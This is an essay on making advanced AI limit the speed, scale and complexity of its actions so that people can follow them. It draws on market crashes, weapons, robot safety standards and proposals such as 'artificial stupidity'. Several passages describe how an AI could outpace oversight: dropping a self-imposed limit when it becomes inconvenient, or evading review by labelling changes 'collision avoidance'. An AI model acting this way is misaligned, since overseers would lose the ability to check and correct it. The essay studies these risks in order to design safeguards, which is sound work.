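# Slowing and simplifying advanced AI where people live and work

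## What the proposal is and the problem it answers

Advanced AI systems may come to do in hours what an office full of people does in months. One proposal is that, wherever people live and work, even AI systems far more capable than people should limit the speed, scale and complexity of their actions to what people can follow. People could then check what the systems do and would have some reason to believe the systems' promises.

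An imaginary city gives an AI control of its traffic signals, building permits and purchasing. The AI could reorganise all three overnight. It might find a cheaper concrete supplier, grant a building permit as a result, move a bus lane because of the permit, and retime the ring road's lights because the lane had moved. Each change might be an improvement, but officials could not tell whether it was, and they could not undo one change without disturbing the others. In the slow version, the AI does the same work over months. It retimes the signals on one corridor, tells the traffic office beforehand how the queues should change, and waits for the traffic counts before starting on the next corridor. It handles permits district by district. It changes purchasing one category of goods at a time, for reasons that fit on a page.

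The slow version combines three limits. A speed limit caps how many actions the AI takes in a given time, or how fast it computes. A scale limit caps how many copies run at once, how many actions they take in parallel, how many people they affect, and how much money they move. A complexity limit caps how many interacting steps an action or plan may have, so that a person can trace it. None of these limits can replace another. For example, an AI might change only one traffic signal a day but choose it by a calculation that runs through every permit in the city, which no person could trace. Making one simple change to every signal at the same moment would be easy to trace, but it could jam the whole city within hours.

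The limits apply in human domains, meaning settings where people live, work or make decisions and where the AI's actions affect them directly, such as streets, markets, courts and hospitals. They do not restrict the speed of an AI that searches for mathematical proofs on its own servers. The aim in human domains is legibility, or how well an informed person can tell from what they see what the AI is doing and why.

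### Why speed threatens control

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose book *Cybernetics* dealt with control in living things and machines, raised this worry before most of the technology existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people might well be able, in principle, to understand any machine they build eventually. But a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then criticism is too late to matter. His examples were a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react, and a factory owner who goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. An off switch would not have saved the factory owner, because he didn't know in time that he should use it. Wiener argued that human action depends on feedback, so people need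 to know when to stop a machine as much as they need the power to stop it. He wanted understanding of machines to develop in step with their performance.

In 2024, Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the argument as explicit premises in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, an AI Impacts wiki page they mark as incomplete. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity as a whole.) They too start with the example of a car. Its stopping distance includes the distance it covers while the driver reacts, which even perfect brakes can't shorten.

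Grace, Young and Hart start from the premise that advancing AI may bring very rapid change in AI, other technologies and society. Their argument depends most on the next premise, that faster change leaves people with less control because people need time to make choices that are better than random. They need time to notice problems and respond before they grow, adjust course, prepare for future problems, and understand a situation well before choosing a response. Grace, Young and Hart then argue that events could move so fast that people play a negligible part in them. Their final premise is that if people do not continue to have a say in the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

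A city needs only the middle part of this argument, which is that officials who take a week to understand a change cannot govern changes that arrive every minute. People can accept this without believing that humanity's survival depends on traffic signals.

The word "speed" also has several meanings here. AI Impacts distinguishes AI systems acting faster than the people they replace, new AI systems appearing faster than comparable technologies did, AI producing other inventions (such as weapons) faster, and society changing faster as a result. Limits on what an AI does in human domains directly affect how fast it acts. A laboratory could still produce a new model or weapon every month without breaking those limits. The limits slow social change only to the extent that the AI's own actions cause it.

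Grace, Young and Hart list five counterarguments, some much more damaging to the proposal than others. They note that it is unclear whether AI will accelerate progress much more than other classes of technology. The same reasoning would also justify alarm about a wide range of technologies, without picking out the ones that deserve it. And anyone who predicts something as rare as the destruction of humanity should carry a heavy burden of proof. These points count against a forecast of extinction, but much less against a rule for a town hall, where the harm at issue is a blocked road or a wrongly refused permit. They also doubt whether deliberate steering plays a large role in the survival of civilisations. If nobody was ever steering, faster change would not cause a loss of control. That may be true of civilisations, but in a city people do set the signal timings, and residents can complain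 about them.

The remaining counterargument, which is harder to answer, is that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, along with the risks themselves. If a monitoring AI can keep up with the city's AI at full speed, officials may not need anything to slow down. But they would then have to trust the monitor, which they cannot follow in real time either. That arrangement may still be a good one, for example where the monitor is much simpler than the system it watches, but someone would have to show this at a pace people can follow.

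*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues at length that the world already slows fast machines down, an objection missing from *AI Impacts'* list. It claims that knowledge of the physical world grows no faster than experiments run, and that major breakthroughs take months to years, so even a superintelligent system would gain competence in "an explosion in slow motion". On this view, waiting for authorisation holds back a fast agent more than a slow one. As a hypothetical example, if a permit takes two months, a human team that needs six months to search for a design loses no time, because the permit arrives during the search. An agent fifty times as fast finishes its search in under four days, then sits idle for about eight weeks.

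This is a fair correction to stories in which everything happens overnight, and a good argument for keeping the permit office. But such delays protect people only where somebody maintains the checkpoint and the agent cannot get round it. Much of what matters in a city, such as signal timings, prices and places in a queue, is stored on servers, where changes don't have to wait for an experiment to finish or concrete to set.

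### The slow chief executive

In his paper *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre illustrates the difference in speed with a human chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly expanding company. Aguirre is at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced AI.

An AI's speed ratio is how many times faster than a person it thinks or works on a given task. At a speed ratio of 50, the chief executive's eight-hour day is 8 × 50 = 400 hours of work for the company, which is fifty working days, or ten working weeks. A ten-minute phone call takes slightly more than a full working day of the company's time. If the AI staff work through the weekend, they do 3,200 hours of work in the 64 hours between five o'clock on Friday and nine o'clock on Monday. The chief executive therefore misses 400 working days, which is over a year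 and a half of ordinary office life.

In the story, as Clark (2025) retells it in *Import AI 435*, the company develops well-meaning ways to work around a boss who is hardly ever available. It tries to take over as much of the decision-making as it can so that it can run in real time, though nobody rebels. Clark, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, calls the analogy quite persuasive. Aguirre offers it as a warning, but some people recommend handing decisions to machines as good management. Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, argues in his book *No One Works Here* for intentionally taking people out of the loop where machines can make better, faster decisions.

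The speed difference in the analogy does not by itself decide whether control survives, since boards of directors already oversee organisations that outpace them. A board that sits six days a year governs a firm that works about 250, so it is present for roughly one working day in forty, yet shareholders do not usually conclude that control is impossible. The board can do its job because auditors and managers condense a quarter's business into something its members can absorb in an afternoon, and because courts will back it if the managers lie. Aguirre's own summary names two further factors, the limited information that the executive can take in and the divergence between the executive's goals and the company's.

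The figure of 50 is not a measurement either. Earlier in the same year, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre used the example of a company that runs a hundred times as fast as its boss, and he put the output of current AI systems at about ten times human speed. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) repeats Nick Bostrom's comparison between neurons, which fire at most hundreds of times a second, and modern processors, which run at some two billion cycles a second, about ten million times faster. But a processor needs a great many cycles to produce a single word, so a city can learn almost nothing from this comparison of components about how quickly an AI reviews a building permit. Anyone who sets a limit has to measure how much faster the AI is than a person at the task itself.

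Aguirre's larger claim, in *Control Inversion*, is that people and a superintelligence would differ so much in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would become impossible or meaningless, even if the machine's goals were perfectly aligned with ours. In *Keep the Future Human* he compares a person in charge of such a machine to a fern in charge of General Motors. The comparison draws on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics. In Aguirre's rough version, a control system must have as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom.

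The proposal depends on people being able to understand what an AI is doing, and Wiener and Aguirre disagree about whether more time is enough for that. Wiener was inclined to think that people can understand any machine given enough time, in which case a speed limit would give them what they need. If Aguirre is right, more time wouldn't help, just as a fern couldn't understand a set of accounts even with a thousand years to study them. Only a complexity limit could then help, by reducing the degrees of freedom in the AI's behavior until a person had enough controls to manage it. Whether a very capable AI could simplify its behavior that far and still be worth having is an open question, and the answer probably varies from one human domain to another.

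### Three distinctions

**Slowing thought and slowing action.** A cap on the number of actions doesn't limit how much an AI thinks. The city's AI could work out its entire plan in an hour and carry it out over nine months, looking patient to officials throughout. Suppose the city requires a one-week review window between the announcement of an action and its taking effect, during which people can stop it. At a speed ratio of 50, the AI gets fifty weeks of thinking time in that week to prepare an answer to every objection. A cap on computation would reduce this advantage, and Aguirre proposes one, in the form of chips that stop a model from running above a set speed. Such a cap is harder to check than a limit on actions, because a clerk can see how often the lights change but would need access to the hardware to confirm how fast a chip computes.

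**Slowing operation and slowing development.** Most of the public argument of 2026 about slowing AI concerns the rate at which companies build more capable systems. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on an essay that called for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, with the development of superintelligence spread over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its most advanced models. He committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised the same, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?*

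Slowing the development of AI would not slow the AI that a city uses. A company could spend ten years on its next model and then let it run a city's purchasing at full speed, or it could release a model every month and limit each one to one traceable change a week. Some of the reasoning for slower development still applies to cities. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action while that can still alter the outcome, and they want laboratories to publish how long it takes to build and how long it takes to check. A city could record the same two times for changes to its streets. It could also start alone, whereas a laboratory that slows its own work cannot slow its rivals'.

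**Limits that people impose and limits that a stronger party adopts.** People impose a limit on the AI if the city writes a speed limit into its contract and an engineer can cut the AI off for breaking it. That limit is as strong as the contract and the switch. Aguirre's chips would also impose limits, since someone other than the AI would hold the keys. The harder part of the proposal concerns an AI that no contract or switch could bind but that keeps to the limits anyway, so that weaker parties can check its conduct and believe its promises.

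Nobody can force a superintelligence to keep a speed limit it sets for itself. Aguirre imagines "do what the fern wants" written into the bylaws of General Motors, and asks how long it would take before someone rewrote the bylaw. The speed limit has the same weakness, because the AI can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. People can then only notice, stop believing what the AI tells them, and withdraw whatever cooperation it still wanted from them. So the limit can work only through what people learn by watching whether the AI keeps it, if visible restraint is evidence of anything at all. For that, a breach must be easy to spot, and the AI must have something to lose when people spot it.

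An AI might also restrain itself for reasons unrelated to an audience. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an AI that wants only paperclips and could switch on another AI designed to accumulate power. The power-seeking AI would spend all its resources on gaining more power and none on making paperclips, so the paperclip AI, which now faces its own control problem, leaves it switched off. Under the model's assumptions, this restraint would hold even if there were no people. By contrast, slowing down in order to be believed is useful only when someone is watching and can follow what they see.

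### Where the parts come from

The earliest partial proposal collected here is Wiener's 1960 request that understanding keep pace with performance. In 2018, Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy suggested "artificial stupidity", deliberately limiting a machine to roughly human ability on certain tasks. A forum post, *Slowed ASI* (artificial superintelligence), proposes running a very capable AI on hardware that nobody could speed up beyond a low limit, such as DNA computers. Aguirre's March 2025 essay proposes legal and technical caps on computation. The essay's website, Keep The Future Human, also describes composite systems whose components work together in ways that people can monitor and understand, which is close to a complexity limit. The two clocks that Rosenbacke and colleagues described in October 2026 concern the building of AI.

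In these proposals, people set any limits, and the AI has no say. Nobody seems to have published a proposal in which an AI adopts limits for itself, applies them only in human domains, and does so in order to be believed. The full proposal has no author or school behind it, and published objections each address only part of it.

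## Deciding which human domains need limits

One human domain can hold some actions that need strict limits and others that need none. In a hospital, a defibrillator should deliver its shock as soon as it detects a heart rhythm that a shock can correct. A decision about who gets the last intensive-care bed should wait until a doctor has understood it. Whoever sets the limits therefore has to go through a domain action by action, and four questions sort most cases:

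1. Can harm become irreversible before a person could react? Reacting includes noticing the trouble, understanding it and stopping it, which can take hours even where a hand can reach the switch in a second.
2. Do people need to understand and contest the decision, apart from its result? Someone who loses a licence has a claim to reasons and an appeal even if the decision was right.
3. Is speed itself the benefit? An airbag that opens late is useless, but a building permit that arrives a day late is still a building permit.
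4. Do effects spill in from places without limits? If they do, limits inside the domain will not be enough.

An action needs limits if it can cause harm faster than people can respond, or if people must be able to contest it. Where speed is also what makes the AI useful, it can act at full speed within a narrow set of permitted actions, while people change that set only slowly. How far the limits must extend beyond the domain depends on how far the effects of actions within it spread.

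An AI that does a job badly doesn't necessarily need a speed limit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A modest budget is enough of a limit in this case, because the losses were small and customers don't need a right to appeal the price of a drink.

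### What happened in markets

Markets offer the best evidence on what happens when machines interact faster than people can follow, because exchanges record every trade. In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, wrote the report with the futures market regulator.

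*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the regulators' account. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company left the selling to a program that aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

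That target was a kind of speed limit, but it failed because it was set as a share of trading volume, and such a limit loosens whenever other machines trade faster. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the first sales. They soon began passing the same contracts back and forth, which the regulators' report, reprinted by Mother Jones (2010), called a "hot-potato" effect. According to the same report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these traders accounted for nearly 140,000 contracts, over 33% of the volume, though they typically hold no more than three or four thousand at a time. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although lasting buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

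By 2:45:28 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini had fallen 5.1%. Standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and climbed 6.4% in 23 minutes, but many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many of these trades came from small investors' orders.

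The cause of the crash is still disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause it but made it worse by taking the last contracts at a given price before slower traders could. Their records identified the account behind each trade, which is strong evidence of who did what. However, their early analysis also fed into the regulators' report, so the two sources are not independent. The Lincoln Daily News reported that the exchange, which had its own reputation to protect, said the fund's sale probably did not set off the plunge and pointed to general worry about the news. Under any of these explanations, slower participants were trading in a market that had changed before they could understand it.

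Two years later, on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute, through a fault in its own software rather than a contest between rival programs. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched it on. The old function had relied on a counter to stop once an order was filled, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. The server therefore kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' requests. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, roughly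 1,500 a second.

From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but staff did not generally read messages of that type. Once trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. While looking for the fault, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, which made those servers malfunction too.

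Forty-five minutes was enough time to disconnect the system, but Knight had no procedure for doing so when it misbehaved, and staff spent the time trying to work out what was wrong. Wiener's bankrupt factory owner was in the same position. An automatic scale limit would not have depended on anyone diagnosing the fault. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, so if they grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million in under a second. The program responsible was far from intelligent, which supports the point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) that limited systems can be hard to control if they operate at sufficient scale.

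Prices can also move faster than people can react on an ordinary day. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2013) reports 18,520 very fast extreme moves in US share prices from 2006 to 2011, an average of a dozen or more per trading day across all the stocks. In each, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. Price moves that took 100–200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those that took 900–1,000.

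Johnson and colleagues explain the pattern by crowding. In their model, each trader watches the last *m* rises and falls in the price and picks a strategy that has worked recently. The number of meaningfully different strategies is 2^(*m*+1), and the model's behavior depends on the ratio of that number to the number of traders, *N*:

η = 2^(*m*+1) / *N*

Very fast programs have to be simple, so they use only a short stretch of past data (a small *m*). With *m* = 3 there are 16 strategies. If 1,000 programs share them, the ratio of strategies to programs, η, is 0.016. Each strategy then has over 60 programs using it on average, and these programs buy or sell together without any coordination. In this crowded state, price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders, *N*, so ten times as many traders produce swings ten times as large. When strategies outnumber traders, swings grow only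 with the square root of *N*, or about threefold for the same increase in traders.

The model fits the pattern, but price data do not show who traded, and Johnson and colleagues accept that other explanations may emerge. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) offer one in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*. They applied the same thresholds to 100 heavily traded US stocks and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. However, 444 of the 2021 events happened in one airline's shares on a single day, during a short squeeze (when traders who had bet against a stock rush to buy it back). Henrichs and colleagues attribute many of the events to brief shortages of standing orders. Traders cancel their orders, a gap opens, and the next purchase or sale makes the price jump across it. This explanation applies whether the traders are people or programs. To support it, they found that the largest jumps came with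 small trading volumes, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened before an event began.

A rule that slowed the programs would therefore help less if Henrichs and colleagues are right than if Johnson and colleagues are. On both accounts, nobody can step in during an event that lasts half a second, so any protection has to be in place beforehand. The damage is usually modest. Kirilenko and colleagues think that even flash crashes shake some traders' confidence but probably do little harm to markets' ability to direct money to where it is useful.

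### Trading halts

A trading halt stops trades without closing the market. During the five-second pause on 6 May, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to supply the missing orders, and that this led to the recovery. The timing fits that explanation, but this is a single case, and the company was praising its own software. Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses, followed by an auction to restart trading, because a pause removes the advantage of acting before everyone else.

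Five seconds is too short for an official to find out what has gone wrong. The pause let traders and their programs put orders back, but it did not make the market easier to understand. Longer halts are closer to the pace at which people work. After the crash, the SEC and the major US exchanges began a pilot that stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved 10% within five minutes, according to the Lincoln Daily News.

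Trading halts apply only in trouble, so they barely affect trading on a quiet day, whereas speed bumps and batch auctions slow every order. But a halt works only if someone has chosen the right trigger in advance. The United States already had market-wide halts in 2010, and Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the regulators' finding that none of them was triggered on 6 May. A sudden fall in prices is at least easy to measure. If an AI wrongly refused one benefit claim in twenty, there would be no sudden change to trigger a halt, so a domain where harm builds up gradually needs limits that apply all the time.

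### Weapons and nuclear decisions

Stock exchanges can pause trading and cancel trades after a crash, but no referee can make two armies pause, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, built his "flash war" argument on this difference, notably in his book *Army of None* (2018). If two countries deploy autonomous weapons against each other, the weapons may respond to one another in ways that neither side planned, and fighting may escalate before a commander understands that it has begun.

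Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer reach a similar conclusion in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They imagine two hostile swarms of armed drones monitoring each other at close range during a crisis. Each side would have to react almost at once or risk losing its swarm, so a sensor that mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame could start a fight. A bank can test its program against the market's past behavior, but the two sides could not test for this beforehand because each would keep its software secret from the other.

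The usual reply is that slow defences lose. If a ship's crew first detects a missile 27 kilometres away, flying towards them at 900 metres a second, they have 30 seconds before it hits. A crew that had to discuss each interception would sometimes be killed before reaching a decision. Scharre accepts this and counts at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can fire on their own under human supervision. Such weapons have still killed people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

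The reply is convincing for shooting down a missile, a narrow task with a physical target and a few seconds to act. It is much weaker for hitting back, because a counter-attack can still serve its purpose an hour later, and people can use that hour to find out whether there was an attack.

For nuclear weapons, the case for human tempo rests partly on the risk of false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported the launch of American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong. A machine built to retaliate on warning would have treated the report as real unless someone had programmed it to allow for false alarms. Defenders of a fast response answer that a country that waits may lose its missiles on the ground. That argument is much stronger for a country that keeps all its missiles in known silos than for one with missile submarines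 at sea, which can absorb a strike and still retaliate. Keeping nuclear decisions at human tempo may therefore require changes to the forces as well as to the software. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no way to verify compliance.

### Robots near people

Factories have limited the speed of machines near people for decades. The international safety standard ISO 10218 limits an industrial robot's tool to 250 millimetres a second in the slow manual mode used when someone works beside it, for example to teach it a new movement. A person may need a second to notice the tool and move, and in that time it travels 25 centimetres. The same robot can work several times faster behind a fence, where it can't reach anyone.

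A related specification from 2016, ISO/TS 15066, covers robots that share a space with people. One method slows or stops the robot as someone approaches. The robot must keep a distance equal to how far the person walks before it has stopped, plus how far it moves before it begins to brake, plus how far it moves while braking, plus margins for sensor error. By default, the calculation assumes people walk at 1.6 metres a second.

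Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre a second takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. A person approaching it covers 0.64 metres in that time, and the robot covers 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking, so the gap between them must be at least 0.89 metres before safety margins are added. At a quarter of that speed, the robot stops sooner and a gap of about 0.31 metres is enough. The other method allows contact but limits its force, with separate limits for different parts of the body based largely on the pressure that starts to hurt. Under these limits, a heavier robot arm must move more slowly than a lighter one.

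These limits are set by finding what a person can do or bear and deriving the machine's speed from that. They apply only when someone is within reach, so they hardly hinder the machine at other times. Both features would suit an AI in a city, but they would be harder to apply there because no instrument can measure how close a purchasing decision is to putting a local supplier out of business, as a scanner can measure a worker's distance from a robot arm.

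### The test applied to eight domains

| Domain | Can harm become irreversible before people react? | Must people be able to contest the decision? | Is speed the benefit? | Do effects spill in? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Sometimes; exchanges can cancel some trades, but Knight's loss was real | Rarely | Partly | Yes, from linked markets | Fast trading, with automatic halts and caps on each firm's positions |
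| Weapons | Yes | Yes | For interception, but rarely for retaliation | Yes, from the opponent | Fast interception within set bounds; people decide on attacks and on any nuclear use |
| Courts and benefits decisions | Often before an appeal, though seldom within minutes | Yes | No, though long delays also do harm | Yes, through outside data and risk scores | Slow, traceable refusals; favourable decisions can be quick |
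| Political persuasion | Yes, close to a vote | Yes | Very little for the public | Yes, from abroad and through private messages | Limits mainly on scale, tighter before a vote |
| Shared streets and homes | Yes, in a collision | For routes, access and cameras | For avoiding collisions | Yes, for example from navigation apps | Instant braking, slow movement near people, slow changes to routes |
| Emergency medicine | Yes | For consent and scarce care | Yes, for tested treatments | Some, through supplies and staffing | Fast treatment under agreed protocols; people decide who gets scarce care |
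| Power-grid protection | Yes | For who loses power first, decided in advance | Yes | Yes, from power markets and large users | Automatic disconnection, slow changes to settings |
| Cyber defence | Yes | For cutting people off and for counter-attacks | Yes | Yes, attackers keep no limits | Fast isolation that people can undo; people decide on counter-attacks |

The case for limits is clearest in courts and benefits offices, because a decision that nobody can explain or contest is defective even when its result is right. The European Union's AI Act already lists the administration of justice as a high-risk use. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They also argue that occasional checks are a poor way to oversee agents that act continuously.

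Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, shows how speed can make an appeal process ineffective even when people can still use it. The government increased its debt checks from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week, using a method of averaging incomes that was later found to be unlawful. Each person could object, but objecting took more effort than sending an automated letter. The harm also fell mostly on individuals. An agency can usually recover a payment it should not have made, but a family that loses its home while an appeal is pending may never get it back. An AI could therefore grant claims quickly and hold refusals for human review, treating them as consequential actions, meaning those that are costly, hard to reverse or serious for someone.

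Political persuasion is harder to classify. A false message the night before a vote can do lasting harm because an election result is difficult to undo, while the same message six months earlier leaves time for a reply. But slowing each conversation would achieve little if an AI could hold a million slow conversations at once. The most important limit here is on how many people the AI addresses. People also need to know that they are talking to the same system as their neighbours.

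Cyber defence is under growing pressure to speed up. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reports that new AI models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, and calls for tools that let defenders patch faster. If defenders wait a week to fix a vulnerability that an attacker can find in an hour, the attacker will often get in first. Isolating an infected computer quickly carries little risk, because someone can reconnect it the same afternoon. Changing every computer at once is riskier, even when the change is meant to protect them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines.

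### Where machines should stay fast

Slowing down emergency braking or the disconnection of a faulty power line would cause the harm that limits are meant to prevent. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in one second, and it may hit a child in that distance if its software has to wait for the driver's approval before braking. When a power line short-circuits, protective relays (devices that detect a fault and disconnect the line) usually have to act within about a tenth of a second to protect equipment and keep the rest of the grid stable.

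People can still control the rules that such systems follow. Engineers decide what counts as a fault, which lines a relay may disconnect, and which districts lose power first in a shortage. They can test those rules for months, and they need to, because a bad setting does damage as fast as a good one prevents it. During the blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Canada, some relays responded to heavily loaded lines as though they had short circuits and disconnected them, which pushed the load onto other lines and spread the blackout.

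Aviation authorities settled a similar question after two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. An automatic system had told the crew of one airliner to climb and the other aircraft to descend, but an air traffic controller told the airliner's crew to descend. The crew followed the controller, and all 71 people on board the two planes died in the collision. The authorities later made it clear that pilots should follow the automatic instruction when it conflicts with the controller's. They took their time over the rule so that pilots would not have to decide during a flight.

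This arrangement works only if the fast part stays small. An AI that runs a city's traffic could avoid review by calling almost any signal change "collision avoidance". People would have to write the list of emergency triggers in terms that a sensor can check, such as an object within a certain distance of a moving vehicle, and the AI should have to log each use of the exemption. Changes to the list should go through the same review window as changes to a bus route, because an AI that could rewrite the triggers at full speed could exempt any action from review.

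### Effects that cross the boundary

On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange switched three large companies' shares to a slower form of trading. Orders moved to other exchanges with no equivalent rule and possibly fewer buyers, and prices there kept falling. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent, according to CME Group, whose own futures market was already recovering by then. The New York Stock Exchange's limit stayed in place but did not protect the shares. The later pilot scheme was better designed in this respect because the major exchanges adopted it together.

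A fast machine can affect people who have no dealings with it by changing the prices they face. During the flash crash, traders who profit from price differences between markets bought E-minis and sold shares, which passed the selling pressure from futures to stocks. In Knight's case, the SEC found 37 stocks whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Anyone who traded those shares that morning got a different price because of Knight's server. Similarly, a city could limit its own purchasing AI to one traceable change a week and still face suppliers whose software changes the price of concrete every minute.

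Inventions take longer to reach human domains but can change them more. An AI that designs materials on its own servers is outside any human domain, so no limit applies to it. If it finds a cheap substitute for concrete, the local cement works may close within a year, even though the AI never acted in the city. The proposal covers settings where an AI's actions affect people directly, so its scope depends heavily on how its users read "directly". On a narrow reading, the AI could do almost anything through a market or a laboratory. If every eventual effect counted, the limits would cover all research and trade, and the exemption for proofs on a server would disappear.

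It is more workable to limit an effect at the point where it enters the domain. Drug regulators already do this. A company may discover a molecule in an afternoon, but it has to complete trials before it can sell the drug. Building codes and aircraft certification work the same way. Nobody inspects a price before it arrives, but a buyer can choose how often to accept a new one. The city could sign contracts that fix the price of concrete for three months. Its officials would then have time to see an increase coming and look for another supplier, although they would still have to pay the new price if every supplier's software had arrived at the same one.

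## Setting a limit on speed

Once a city has decided which of its AI's actions need a speed limit, it must choose whether to cap how fast the AI thinks or how often it acts. Most published proposals cap the speed of thought, but a city can use facts about its own staff to set a sensible limit on how often the AI acts.

### Caps on thought

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed limiting a machine's hardware until it could do no more than a person. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do most of the mental work people do.) The machine would perform no more operations per second than a human brain. Its working memory would hold two or three items, compared with about seven for a person. Trazzi and Yampolskiy considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because a compressed copy of English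 Wikipedia took up about 12.

They also wanted to add delays. A brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, so the machine should take time over images too. Its decisions should follow something like Hick's law, which holds that the time people need to make a choice grows in proportion to the number of bits of information in it. Choosing among 1,024 equally likely options (ten bits) would therefore take ten times as long as choosing between two (one bit).

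Hick's law describes how quickly people choose, not how quickly they can check someone else's choice. If the city's AI picks one of 1,024 bids for a contract, an official checking that it picked the best one may have to read them all, which takes 512 times as long as reading two. A delay modelled on human reactions would therefore be most inadequate when reviewers had the most to read.

The storage limit is outdated. A language model with seven billion parameters, small by today's standards, needs 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The limit would therefore rule out most of the systems a city might want to slow.

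A more basic problem with the cap on operations is that nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. *Artificial Stupidity*, the shorter journal version (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), gives one estimate equivalent to 10^14 a second and another of at most 10^17. A regulator who chose the higher figure when the lower one was right would let the machine run a thousand times too fast. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge in both versions that even the correct figure might not work. Evolution did not necessarily give the brain efficient algorithms, so a better-designed machine could do more thinking with the same number of operations. They conclude that limiting operations is not enough unless someone also specifies the machine's algorithms and structure. They also concede that the machine might not be generally intelligent under such heavy constraints, and that nobody could build a safe superintelligence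 from their design.

Another reason computation per second is a poor measure of thinking speed is that a chip can have far more computing power than a single chain of thought can use. The online essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* shows this with figures for chips that were current a few years ago. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it needs each token before it can compute the next. One token takes about 200 large calculations in sequence, and each calculation takes at least 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently. At 100 microseconds each, a token takes about 20 milliseconds, so the model can write about 50 tokens a second. By the essay's estimates, a single chip with roughly the brain's capacity has enough raw computing power for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. The chip can use the surplus to answer many people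 at once.

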